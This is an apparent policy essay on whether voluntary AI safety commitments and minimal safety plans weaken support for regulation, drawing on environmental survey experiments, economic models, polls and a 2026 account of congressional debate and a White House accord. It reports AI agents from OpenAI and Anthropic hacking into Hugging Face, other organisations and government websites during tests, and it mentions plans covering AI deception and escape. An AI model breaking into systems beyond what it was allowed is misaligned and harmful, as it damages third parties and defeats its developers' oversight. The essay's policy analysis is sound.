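The plan leaves out two kinds of harm. The first is mistakes, in which an AI causes harm without knowing it would. The researchers expect ordinary safety engineering to make these rare. The second is structural risk, meaning harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems and that no single developer could have prevented. The researchers say such risks are much harder for a developer to address and often require new norms or institutions.

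In its opening pages, Google's safety plan describes technical work as "only half of the picture" and says effective governance has to complement it. It calls for broader agreement on standards, so that competition doesn't lead companies to cut back on safety. This could mean voluntary standards as well as law, and one of the plan's main contributors, Séb Krier, later rejected Plan A as unrealistic. Still, a lobbyist would have to ignore those pages to cite the plan as proof that Google has safety handled. A legislator could quote them to show that a frontier developer does not think companies can solve the whole problem by themselves.

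Dickens recommends broader plans, with several actions that don't all depend on the same conditions. Suppose three actions each have an independent 60% chance of working. A plan that needs all three succeeds 22% of the time, while a plan that needs only one succeeds 94% of the time. The broadest plan he knew of was the 2025 survey of governance strategies that called light regulation "extremely unsafe". Its preferred strategy is for governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development and then use them. Regulation can add breadth because a regulator with its own inspectors may still catch a danger that a company's safety team missed.

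### From a grade to a law

Legislators have used comparisons between companies before. When a California legislative committee analysed SB 53, it compared developers' own safety reports, though not grades.

Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that the number of companies taking part showed that they cared. But *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had announced five participants in December 2025, so the number did not rise in the following edition, and xAI stopped responding. Tegmark also mentioned the grades' political purpose when he discussed the December edition with Euronews (2025). He said that AI was less regulated in the United States than sandwiches, and that lobbying against binding safety standards continued.

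By early December 2026, members of Congress had produced three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, one of them still a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. One would also require a licence before release, and none would override stronger state laws.

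This would give somebody outside the company the power to say no, which the institute's experts found missing. But the resemblance doesn't show that the grades influenced the proposals, because the sponsors had many other reasons to act by then, including a summer of incidents involving AI agents. A bill that listed the grades among its findings, or a sponsor who said the grades had changed the text, would be much better evidence. Experiments can separately test whether learning about a plan's weaknesses makes people support regulation more.

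### How a low grade can reassure

The institute grades companies against fixed standards, but readers tend to turn the grades into a ranking. The summary of an AFP report in Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) opens with Anthropic coming first, then mentions that the industry is failing to deal with existential threats. Krishan opens by describing Anthropic as the world's safest AI company according to independent experts, but he does so to point out that the same experts criticised its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls.

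Companies have a commercial reason to advertise a high rank. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs, but recommends them for comparing how suppliers govern themselves. Anthropic could leave out the D+ and truthfully tell a customer or a senator that independent experts had ranked it first.

Anthropic could even say that it was improving. Between December and July, it dropped its promise to pause, but its grade for existential safety rose from D to D+ and its grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. The experts may have had good reasons for the higher grades, since the new policy is more detailed and provides for outside review. They also criticised Anthropic for dropping the promise and asked it to reverse that decision. But a legislator who saw only the grades would conclude that Anthropic's promises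 had become stronger.

The institute could make the grades harder to misuse by capping each company's overall grade at its grade for existential safety. Anthropic would then tie for first with a D+. Lobbyists would have much less to quote, though the overall grades would no longer distinguish Meta from Mistral.

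## Survey experiments on whether voluntary measures reduce support for law

Lobbyists can quote a company's safety framework or its top ranking, but it's rarely clear from letters and bills whether a law would have had more support if the framework or ranking hadn't existed. Researchers can test this more directly by choosing at random who hears about a voluntary measure, then comparing how many people in each group want a law. In experiments on environmental policy, weak measures often reduced support for strong ones. Experiments on climate adaptation and geoengineering, which are more like plans made in case government fails, gave mixed results.

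### Voluntary programmes and environmental law

For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments to learn how voters, activists and government officials would respond to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to limit the harm they do. According to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a later article on the same question, they asked about government regulation of six environmental issues. Audubon, a bird conservation society, helped them study activists.

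Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

The results for activists and officials are the most worrying for critics of voluntary commitments. Voters might change their minds because they have never thought about the subject, but environmental activists presumably have. And voluntary commitments have to reassure officials if that reassurance is to affect the law.

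Malhotra later wrote in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that companies may do more than the law requires to signal that they are trying to solve the problem themselves, so that "onerous regulations" look unnecessary. He suggested that stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices plunge, may have helped to keep governments from imposing a tax. In this version of the reassurance argument, companies make the case through their behaviour rather than through lobbying.

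AI companies would find it hard to meet the condition that made the effect strongest. Some developers have no safety framework. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored how well companies had kept their 2023 promises, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. The scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. A senator who knows this has less reason to feel reassured than an official who hears that a whole industry has reformed itself. But many people will hear about the commitments without learning how the companies scored.

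### Just enough self-regulation

Malhotra and colleagues tested how people react to self-regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, had earlier modeled how much self-regulation companies would choose to offer. In their economic model, people can campaign for a law, but campaigning is expensive, so companies can deter a campaign by regulating themselves enough to make the law less worth fighting for.

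Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pollution law would be worth $100 million to the people who live near some factories, and that a campaign costing them $30 million would be certain to get it passed.

1. If the factories do nothing, the residents gain 100 − 30 = $70 million by campaigning, so they campaign.
2. If the factories voluntarily make cuts worth $50 million to the residents, the law would add another $50 million. This is still more than the cost of the campaign, so they campaign anyway.
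3. If the factories make cuts worth $70 million, the law would add only $30 million, which the campaign would use up. The residents stay at home, and the factories have no reason to do any more.

The residents in this example lose nothing, because they get $70 million whether they campaign or not, and the factories save money if the voluntary cuts are cheaper than obeying the law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* derives the conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off, once we count the cost of influencing policy. So crowding out isn't always a mistake, because people have good reason to care less about a law if companies have already achieved most of what it would.

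The result depends on the residents knowing what the cuts are worth. If they believe the cuts are worth twice their real value, the factories can avoid a campaign with cuts worth only $35 million, which the residents take to be worth $70 million. The residents then get half of what they could have had. Publishing the true figure would either start a campaign or frighten the factories into doing more. This is a good economic argument for exposing the limits of safety frameworks, whose real value almost nobody can judge.

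A small extension covers the futility argument. Let V be the value of the law, S the value of the voluntary measures, C the cost of the campaign and p the chance that the campaign succeeds. The residents campaign if

p(V − S) > C,

so the least that the factories can get away with is

S = V − C/p.

If success is certain, this is $70 million, as before. If the chance of success is 50%, it falls to $100 million − $30 million/0.5 = $40 million, and if the chance is 30%, it falls to zero. When people become convinced that no law can pass, they lose the voluntary measures as well as the law. By this reasoning, researchers who want companies to adopt a minimal plan should want them to worry about regulation, even if the researchers privately think regulation is unlikely.

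Maxwell and his co-authors also found some evidence that companies behave this way. They treated growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and companies released fewer toxic chemicals where membership grew. This is much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because places where people join conservation groups probably differ in other ways too. But it fits Karnofsky's suggestion that AI companies might adopt safety standards partly because they expect regulation.

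The model fits AI less well in other respects. Residents near a factory can notice a smell or test the water, and they can try again next year if the company disappoints them. Many of the people a misaligned AI might harm live in other countries and can't campaign for an American law, and a takeover may leave nobody able to try again.

Egorov and Harstad's later model, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), adds boycotts. If there is no regulator, companies regulate themselves to end or avoid a boycott. If there is a regulator, they do it to head off public regulation, and activists continue their boycotts to make regulation more likely. They also conclude that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A delay of a few years might be acceptable for a factory that leaks slowly, but if AI timelines are short, it could mean that the law takes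 effect only after the most dangerous systems exist.

### Nudging out a carbon tax

In 2017, there was little evidence that weak policies displace strong ones. The economist Richard Thaler wrote that the only reference anyone gave for this fear was a newspaper commentary by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. According to *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein, Hagmann and Ho read the commentary and were perplexed to find no evidence for a claim that seemed testable by experiment. The three ran six experiments and published them in 2019 as *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*.

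A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without forbidding any option. The nudge in these experiments was for electricity companies to sign customers up to a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out. The stronger policy was a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon emissions. Respondents imagined they were policymakers. All of them could choose to introduce the tax. Some were also offered the nudge, and could choose either policy, both or neither.

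In some later experiments, the researchers instead varied whether respondents decided on the nudge before or after deciding on the tax. They also tried a different problem, asking about an expansion of Social Security alongside a nudge that enrolled workers in a retirement savings plan.

| Experiment | Respondents | Support for the strong policy, nudge not yet on offer | Support, nudge on offer or already decided | p-value |
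|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: carbon tax | 201 online | 70% | 55% | 0.025 |
| 1B: carbon tax | 401 online | 72% | 63% | 0.069 |
| 1B: carbon tax, costs stressed | 399 online | 46% | 38% | 0.114 |
| 2: carbon tax with the energy nudge | 402 online | 45% | 26% | < 0.001 |
| 2: carbon tax with the retirement nudge | 400 online | 44% | 44% | 0.91 |
| 3A: carbon tax, by order | 409 online | 61% | 43% | < 0.001 |
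| 3A: Social Security, by order | 401 online | 59% | 41% | < 0.001 |
| 3B: carbon tax, by order | Policy graduates | 76% | 59% | 0.001 |
| 3B: Social Security, by order | Policy graduates | 64% | 54% | 0.068 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the nudge had no effect. Three of the results are too uncertain to be more than weak evidence on their own, but support fell in every case where the nudge addressed the same problem as the tax. When the researchers pooled their environmental experiments, they found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37), which social scientists usually call small to moderate.

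A retirement nudge did not reduce support for a carbon tax, so a dislike of introducing two policies at once can't explain the results. Order alone can't explain them either, because deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

The policy graduates were alumni of a public policy school at Carnegie Mellon University. Of the 641 who completed the survey, 54% said that their current or past work involved public policy, and the researchers found significant crowding out in both policy areas among this group. Professional experience didn't prevent the effect, just as it hadn't among the officials whom Malhotra and colleagues studied. But only about one in seven of the alumni who received the invitation completed the survey, and they may not be typical.

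Respondents generally thought the nudge would be about as effective as the tax, or more effective, although the tax would reduce emissions much more. Hagmann and his co-authors suspect that people overestimate cheap measures because they don't want to pay for expensive ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because even respondents who knew the tax was more effective supported it less when the nudge was available.

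### What happened when people learned the nudge was weak

The sixth experiment comes closest to testing the exposure argument. The researchers randomly assigned 757 people to four groups. One group decided on the tax before the nudge. The other three decided on the nudge first, and two of these received extra information. The researchers told one group that the nudge would have only a small total effect and that most carbon emissions came from other sources. They told the other that revenue from the carbon tax could pay for cuts to other taxes.

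| Group | Support for the tax | Support for the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tax first | 70% | 78% |
| Nudge first | 60% | 82% |
| Nudge first, with its small effect explained | 72% | 79% |
| Nudge first, with tax cuts explained | 73% | 84% |

Learning that the nudge was weak raised support for the tax by 11 percentage points compared with hearing only about the nudge (p = 0.024). Support for the nudge didn't noticeably fall, even though its average effectiveness rating dropped from 3.13 to 2.44 out of 5. People still thought a small, cheap improvement was worth having. In Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, Ho said realistic expectations about nudges would let governments use them without undermining more effective climate policies.

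This is somewhat encouraging for researchers who write minimal plans. If they tell companies to monitor their AI, and tell legislators in the same document that monitoring isn't enough, they may be able to make companies safer without making a law less likely. With its low grades, the Future of Life Institute gives lawmakers a similar warning about companies' own plans.

But the experiment supports a weaker claim than the exposure argument makes. People who learned that the nudge was weak were only 2 points more likely to support the tax than people who decided on the tax first, and with groups of this size the margin of error on that difference is about nine points either way. The warning seems to have restored the support that the nudge took away, but there is no good evidence that it raised support any further.

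In terms of the earlier break-even calculation, a plan that hides its limits may reduce the chance of government action, while a candid plan may leave that chance roughly unchanged. A candid plan could raise that chance only if people learned something new from it about the danger itself. Many safety plans explain how an AI could deceive its developers or escape, whereas the researchers warned only that the nudge was weak. Legislators who had never heard of scheming might learn more from Hobbhahn's plan than respondents who already knew about climate change learned from the experiment.

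### Does it matter whether the weak measure is on offer?

The second experiment suggests another reason for optimism. Everyone in it read about a nudge before deciding on the tax, including the people who could only choose whether to introduce the tax. Some of these people read about the energy nudge and others about the retirement nudge, and support for the tax was 45% in one group and 44% in the other. So reading about a relevant weak measure made almost no difference to support unless people could choose that measure, in which case support fell to 26%.

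The researchers didn't design the experiment to test this, and the distinction is less clear in everyday politics. But if crowding out depends on an easy alternative, companies' frameworks and pledges are more likely to cause it than independent researchers' plans, because a senator can't introduce those plans instead of a bill.

### Plans for the failure of climate policy

Climate adaptation is a closer parallel to AI safety plans that assume no regulation than nudges or industry programmes are. Those try to solve a problem, while adaptation prepares people for warming that emissions cuts fail to prevent, for example by building sea walls. Many environmentalists once avoided discussing adaptation for fear that it would make emissions cuts seem less necessary. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore called the belief that we can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness".

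In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015), Amanda Carrico and colleagues found no evidence that learning about adaptation weakened support for reducing emissions. This may be because adaptation measures such as sea walls remind people that the sea is rising.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. It is much more like a substitute for emissions cuts than a sea wall is, so the fear that it will crowd them out is stronger. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk and colleagues tested for this effect with more than 650 people, measuring their own efforts to reduce emissions rather than their support for policies. People who learned about the particles did more to reduce emissions than people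 who hadn't, apparently because they found the idea threatening.

Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues surveyed 984 American adults for *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017) and told some of them about ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Learning about certain methods, including machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air, made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly reduced support for policies to cut emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Learning about reforestation did not make climate change seem less threatening, and it increased conservatives' support for such policies.

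These results suggest that a fallback plan reduces support for the main policy if it makes the danger look smaller, and may increase support if it makes the danger look worse. Shlegeris's plan for ten worried employees would probably make the danger look worse, since few people would find it comforting that so much depends on them. A roadmap in which AI does a century of safety research within a year seems more like carbon removal, because it offers a technical solution that most readers can't evaluate.

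The comparison with climate change is also limited because people in these experiments already knew that governments were trying to cut emissions and had heard arguments for doing so. Someone who hears about an AI safety plan may be learning of the danger for the first time, and their reaction could depend heavily on which part of the plan they hear about.

### What surveys have found about AI

Web searches turn up no experiment in which people were told about AI companies' safety commitments and then asked whether they support regulation. Existing surveys record people's stated preferences, which help in judging how much support for regulation companies would have to weaken.

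In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, conducted in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and operated either nationally or internationally.

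People in every country strongly agreed that AI requires regulation. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only about three points more likely if it put governments in charge instead of companies. If we ignore everything else in the proposals, people chose government regulation about 51.5% of the time and self-regulation about 48.5%.

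The preference for government also varied by country and by how AI was used. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured government, those in India and South Africa showed no clear preference, and those in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation. Across the seven countries, people clearly favoured government for AI in policing and warfare, but not for AI in the workplace.

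So people seem to care more about whether somebody makes AI safe than about who does it. That helps a lobbyist who makes the reassurance argument, because many voters might accept a company's programme if they thought it aimed at safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI at work, in policing and in war, not about companies training models that could escape human control. They also didn't tell respondents what companies were already doing, so they didn't test crowding out.

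American polls that ask about the choice directly find a much larger gap. In a June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute advocates AI regulation, and its questions described the dangers. Direct questions also let people focus on one difference, whereas a conjoint experiment makes them weigh several at once, as they would with a real bill.

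Voters already distrusted companies when the same institute began polling. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of American voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, and that 56% wanted a federal agency to do it, with 14% against. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* surveyed more than 1,600 Americans during a dispute between Anthropic and the government over a new model. It found that people trusted the government to judge a model's safety twice as much as they trusted Anthropic.

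Not every poll agrees. An opinion article in The Hill cites a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 62% of voters wanted the technology industry, not lawmakers, to lead on AI regulation. The results evidently depend a lot on the question asked. Someone may doubt both that executives will behave well and that a senator can write sensible rules for software.

People who trust AI companies might still be the easiest to reassure. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a nationally representative survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Lundgren and Tallberg, by contrast, found no significant link between trust in technology companies and agreement that AI requires regulation. Trust may matter more for severe restrictions, since people can easily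 trust a company and still agree that it needs some regulation. Neither result shows that a company could reduce support for a law by earning people's trust.

### A weaker law as the alternative

In AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% of voters chose a ban on data centres when the alternative was to build them under no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the alternative was safety standards. At first glance, this difference looks like crowding out.

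But this result is possible even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 38 like the ban best, 19 like standards best but prefer a ban to no rules, and 43 like the ban least. Then 57 voters choose the ban over no rules and 38 choose it over standards, as in the survey. Hagmann and his co-authors avoided this problem by letting people choose both policies.

The alternative in this survey was also a set of mandatory standards, not a company's promise. Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. If anything, a moderate law may draw support away from both a ban and doing nothing. That might be a setback for campaigners who want a complete halt, but not for people who want audits or licences.

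### How far the findings apply to safety plans

The environmental experiments make it fairly likely that voluntary commitments could reduce support for AI regulation among people who hear about them. The effect appeared among voters, activists, officials and people with policy experience, and in more than one policy area. A 19-point drop, the largest in the carbon tax experiments, would reduce the share who prefer required review of AI models from 65% to 46%. That would still be twice the share who now prefer voluntary review, although some of those who changed their minds would presumably come to prefer voluntary review.

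There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect with AI. A carbon tax makes people's own heating and transport more expensive, so they have a motive to believe in a cheaper solution. Few voters expect to pay for an audit of Anthropic. The nudge in the experiments was something a government would require, whereas AI safety promises come from companies that most Americans in these polls don't trust. On the other hand, people are even less able to judge a safety framework than an energy plan, so they may overestimate it more easily.

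Minimal plans are different because their authors say the plans are inadequate. Hobbhahn compares his to a car that has brakes but no airbags, which serves roughly the same purpose as the researchers' warning about the nudge. However, the researchers gave everyone the warning immediately before asking about the tax. A legislator may never hear a safety plan's warning, or may forget it before voting. The experiment therefore gives authors a reason to repeat a plan's limits whenever they talk to officials.

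None of these experiments tested the futility argument. Hagmann and his co-authors told people that a weak policy was weak, but didn't tell them that the strong one would never pass. Critics should worry most about the sentence in Hobbhahn's post where he assumes no major legislation, and a warning that his technical measures are insufficient does not correct that assumption. People who are told both that the voluntary plan is inadequate and that the law is hopeless might give up.

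An experiment on AI could separate these effects with five groups, all of which would read the same description of the danger and then say whether they supported a particular bill. One group would read nothing else. The others would also read about:

- companies' safety frameworks;
- the same frameworks and their main gaps;
- a minimal plan whose author calls it insufficient;
- the same plan with the author's prediction that no major law will pass in time.

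Such an experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 65% to 55%, and about 4,000 in each group to detect a fall to 62%. Surveys of ordinary voters can reach that size, but Congress has only 535 voting members, and few of them would answer. To study the people who vote on AI bills, researchers will probably have to rely on state and local officials, congressional staff and the record of what members said.

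## The 2026 incidents and the White House accord

In September 2026, members of Congress faced a real version of the choice in the survey experiments, between a weak measure and a strong one. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, and senators were trying to pass a safety law. On 29 September, six companies signed a list of voluntary promises at the White House. The timing was ideal for anyone who wanted to argue that such promises made a law unnecessary.

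### The incidents and the pauses

During a security test in July, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests. According to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had tried to access an Australian government site, and a few days later it acknowledged that they had accessed the websites of three US federal agencies.

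Both companies had published safety frameworks, so nobody could blame the incidents on developers that had made no promises.

The companies responded by pausing some of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some outside tests and some of its riskier training. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model, which hadn't met its safety standards in internal tests. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that "we are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model", as Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports.

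OpenAI gave up a product launch without any law requiring it to, which is some evidence for self-regulation. But its agents had already escaped several times by then, and OpenAI decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release.

### Calls for rules from inside the industry

Some people in the industry wanted more than pauses. Employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, and Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. Amodei wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these steps, the only one a company can take alone.

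OpenAI had asked for binding rules before the incidents happened. In early June, Altman toured Capitol Hill with a plan for federal oversight that included mandatory review of models. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* also describes a less noble motive. States were passing their own laws, and companies were growing impatient for Congress to deal with the resulting patchwork.

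President Trump had just signed an order suggesting that companies share their latest models with the government for a 30-day review before release. The companies hoped this would strengthen their case for a federal law. So companies covered by a voluntary measure don't always use it to argue against a binding one. But these companies also hoped a federal law would make their dealings with the states easier.

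The September calls met resistance from Trump and leading Republicans. Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to WSVN's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. Representative Roger Williams told Reuters that he would start by letting the private sector compete and grow. Representative Ralph Norman accepted that voters wanted guardrails but thought these would take a lot of time, and said he was for limited government. Neither representative claimed that companies had the danger under control in the remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

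Senator Rick Scott was sceptical in another way, asking whether Congress had managed to secure elections or balance a budget. His pessimism was about Congress and is distinct from the futility argument.

### What the companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. It takes its name from Trump's preferred term for AI, which he ordered government agencies to use from the same day. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agreed to:

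- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses the controls;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the reports.

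The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. Trump signed the accord along with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and several others came to the White House but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

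The accord leaves out two of the largest American technology companies and every developer in China and Europe. These gaps may limit how much it weakens demand for regulation. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes weakened that demand most when every company in an industry had joined.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or specify one way of testing models. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board, so legislators may never see the results.

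Still, the six companies' voluntary promise of outside audits goes further than SB 53. Legislators had removed an audit requirement from that bill a year earlier to satisfy its opponents. A legislator who wants to restore it can now say that the biggest developers have already accepted the principle.

The accord weakly invites regulation. It says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it sets no date and commits nobody to support a bill. Still, the companies also wrote that they considered the controls critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies", so the text presents the promises neither as a replacement for law nor as a reason to avoid it.

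### What people said the accord was for

Officials treated the accord as a replacement for regulation much more than its text does. When reporters asked why the country should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people," which is close to the simplest form of the reassurance argument. He also said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provided regulation. According to the Polish broadcaster RMF24 (*AI zyskuje nową nazwę i własną „konstytucję”. Jest podpis Trumpa*), he foresaw no further rules at this stage and promised to tell the world if anything went wrong.

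Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up Trump's terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

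The companies were more careful. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the promises "should give people more confidence" that AI would work as intended. If he was right, some people will be more confident before any auditor has checked anything. But he didn't say that the promises made a law unnecessary, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both spent the month asking for one.

Senate Democrats wanted binding rules. Before the lunch, their leader, Chuck Schumer, predicted that the meeting would be "an utter failure" unless it produced real guardrails. Senator Brian Schatz asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their value. He said he didn't mean any individual chief executive. His argument holds even if Trump is right about the executives' characters, because even an outstanding chief executive has to answer to investors.

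### Has anyone used the accord against a bill?

The best opportunity came on the day of the signing. Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. The bill would have done much of what the accord does, but with a government body in charge, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

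| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | The companies, at regular meetings | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Outside scrutiny | Each company works with an auditor or evaluator, who assesses its controls | The board gets access to new models at least 45 days before release |
| If something goes wrong | The company fixes it, and a committee of its board checks | The company reports it within 30 days, or within 72 hours if it imminently threatens national security |
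| Legal force | None | The board can enforce its standards |

In Roll Call's account, Cruz thought the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted a federal law to deal with the patchwork of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as a race with China. None of the reasons Roll Call reported was that the accord made the bill unnecessary. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

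Cruz had spent two years trying to override state laws, so some of this may have been an excuse. But the accord wasn't the excuse, because the White House published the text only later that day, although Cruz may well have known what was coming.

Speaker Mike Johnson came closer when, after the lunch, he declined to commit the House to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its internal controls and several layers of review. Critics of voluntary commitments had feared since 2023 that legislators would answer questions about law by pointing to companies' promises. CalChamber had done something similar in the fight over SB 1047, but the Speaker, unlike a trade group, can decide whether the House votes on a bill.

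But Johnson didn't cite the accord against a named bill, and he had made up his mind before the lunch. The day before, he had told Fox Business that "we do not need to jump in and hyper-regulate this", because the United States would then lose the race to China. The accord let him offer reassurance in the White House driveway, but there is no sign that it changed his position.

By contrast, Thom Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the 2025 moratorium on state laws, doubted that one meeting could settle AI regulation. As a first step, he suggested asking the industry which rules it could impose on itself, perhaps with some kind of certification. Those voluntary rules might then become a draft for legislation, as Karnofsky had hoped.

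Web searches found no lawmaker or lobbyist who has cited the accord as a reason to reject a particular bill. Some may have done so privately, and opponents will have more bills to use it against in 2027.

### Bills that stalled without the accord's help

On 16 September, two weeks before the signing, another senator, Republican Rand Paul, blocked a bill backed by his fellow Republican John Kennedy. It would have required every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch operated by its developer. Paul thought Congress should understand AI better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objections had nothing to do with companies' promises. He offered a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over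 superintelligence risks* (2026).

The more serious negotiations had also run into trouble early. On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far a law should go. Warner thought the bill Cruz and Klobuchar supported relied too much on reporting incidents after they happened. On the morning of 29 September, hours before the accord was signed, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a bill before the election.

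The calendar was another obstacle. Before the meeting, The Standard's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds* reported that the House was in recess until early November and the Senate was about to leave, so Congress was "all but certain" not to pass comprehensive AI legislation before the vote. Some House Democrats had asked Johnson to delay the recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

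Congress's failure to pass a law that autumn is therefore very weak evidence that the accord did any damage. Suppose, to use an invented number, that without the accord Congress would have had a 5% chance of passing a safety law before the election. Even if the accord destroyed that chance completely, it would have changed the outcome only one time in 20.

Congress had seemed unlikely to pass AI legislation that year even before the Hugging Face attack. When a reporter asked Senator Maria Cantwell in June whether it could, she replied, "It's June." Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the legislation.

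### Binding rules that were already on their way

State and European rules can bind companies without Congress, but most of those that advanced in 2026 began before the incidents. One example is Illinois's SB 315, which Semafor described as relatively strong in June, when both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. By then OpenAI was urging Congress to build on state laws like this one, whereas in 2025 Lehane had asked California to accept agreements with federal agencies in place of its own rules.

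California legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in early 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required people who audit AI systems to register with the state. The 2026 incidents came too late to have prompted these bills, though they may have helped such bills attract support. The accord doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, and a register could help answer that question.

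In 2024, European Union legislators set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while a company that breaks the White House accord risks embarrassment.

Even the main federal inquiry probably wasn't a response to the attack. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation was more likely a direct response, since he opened it in September to look into the attack.

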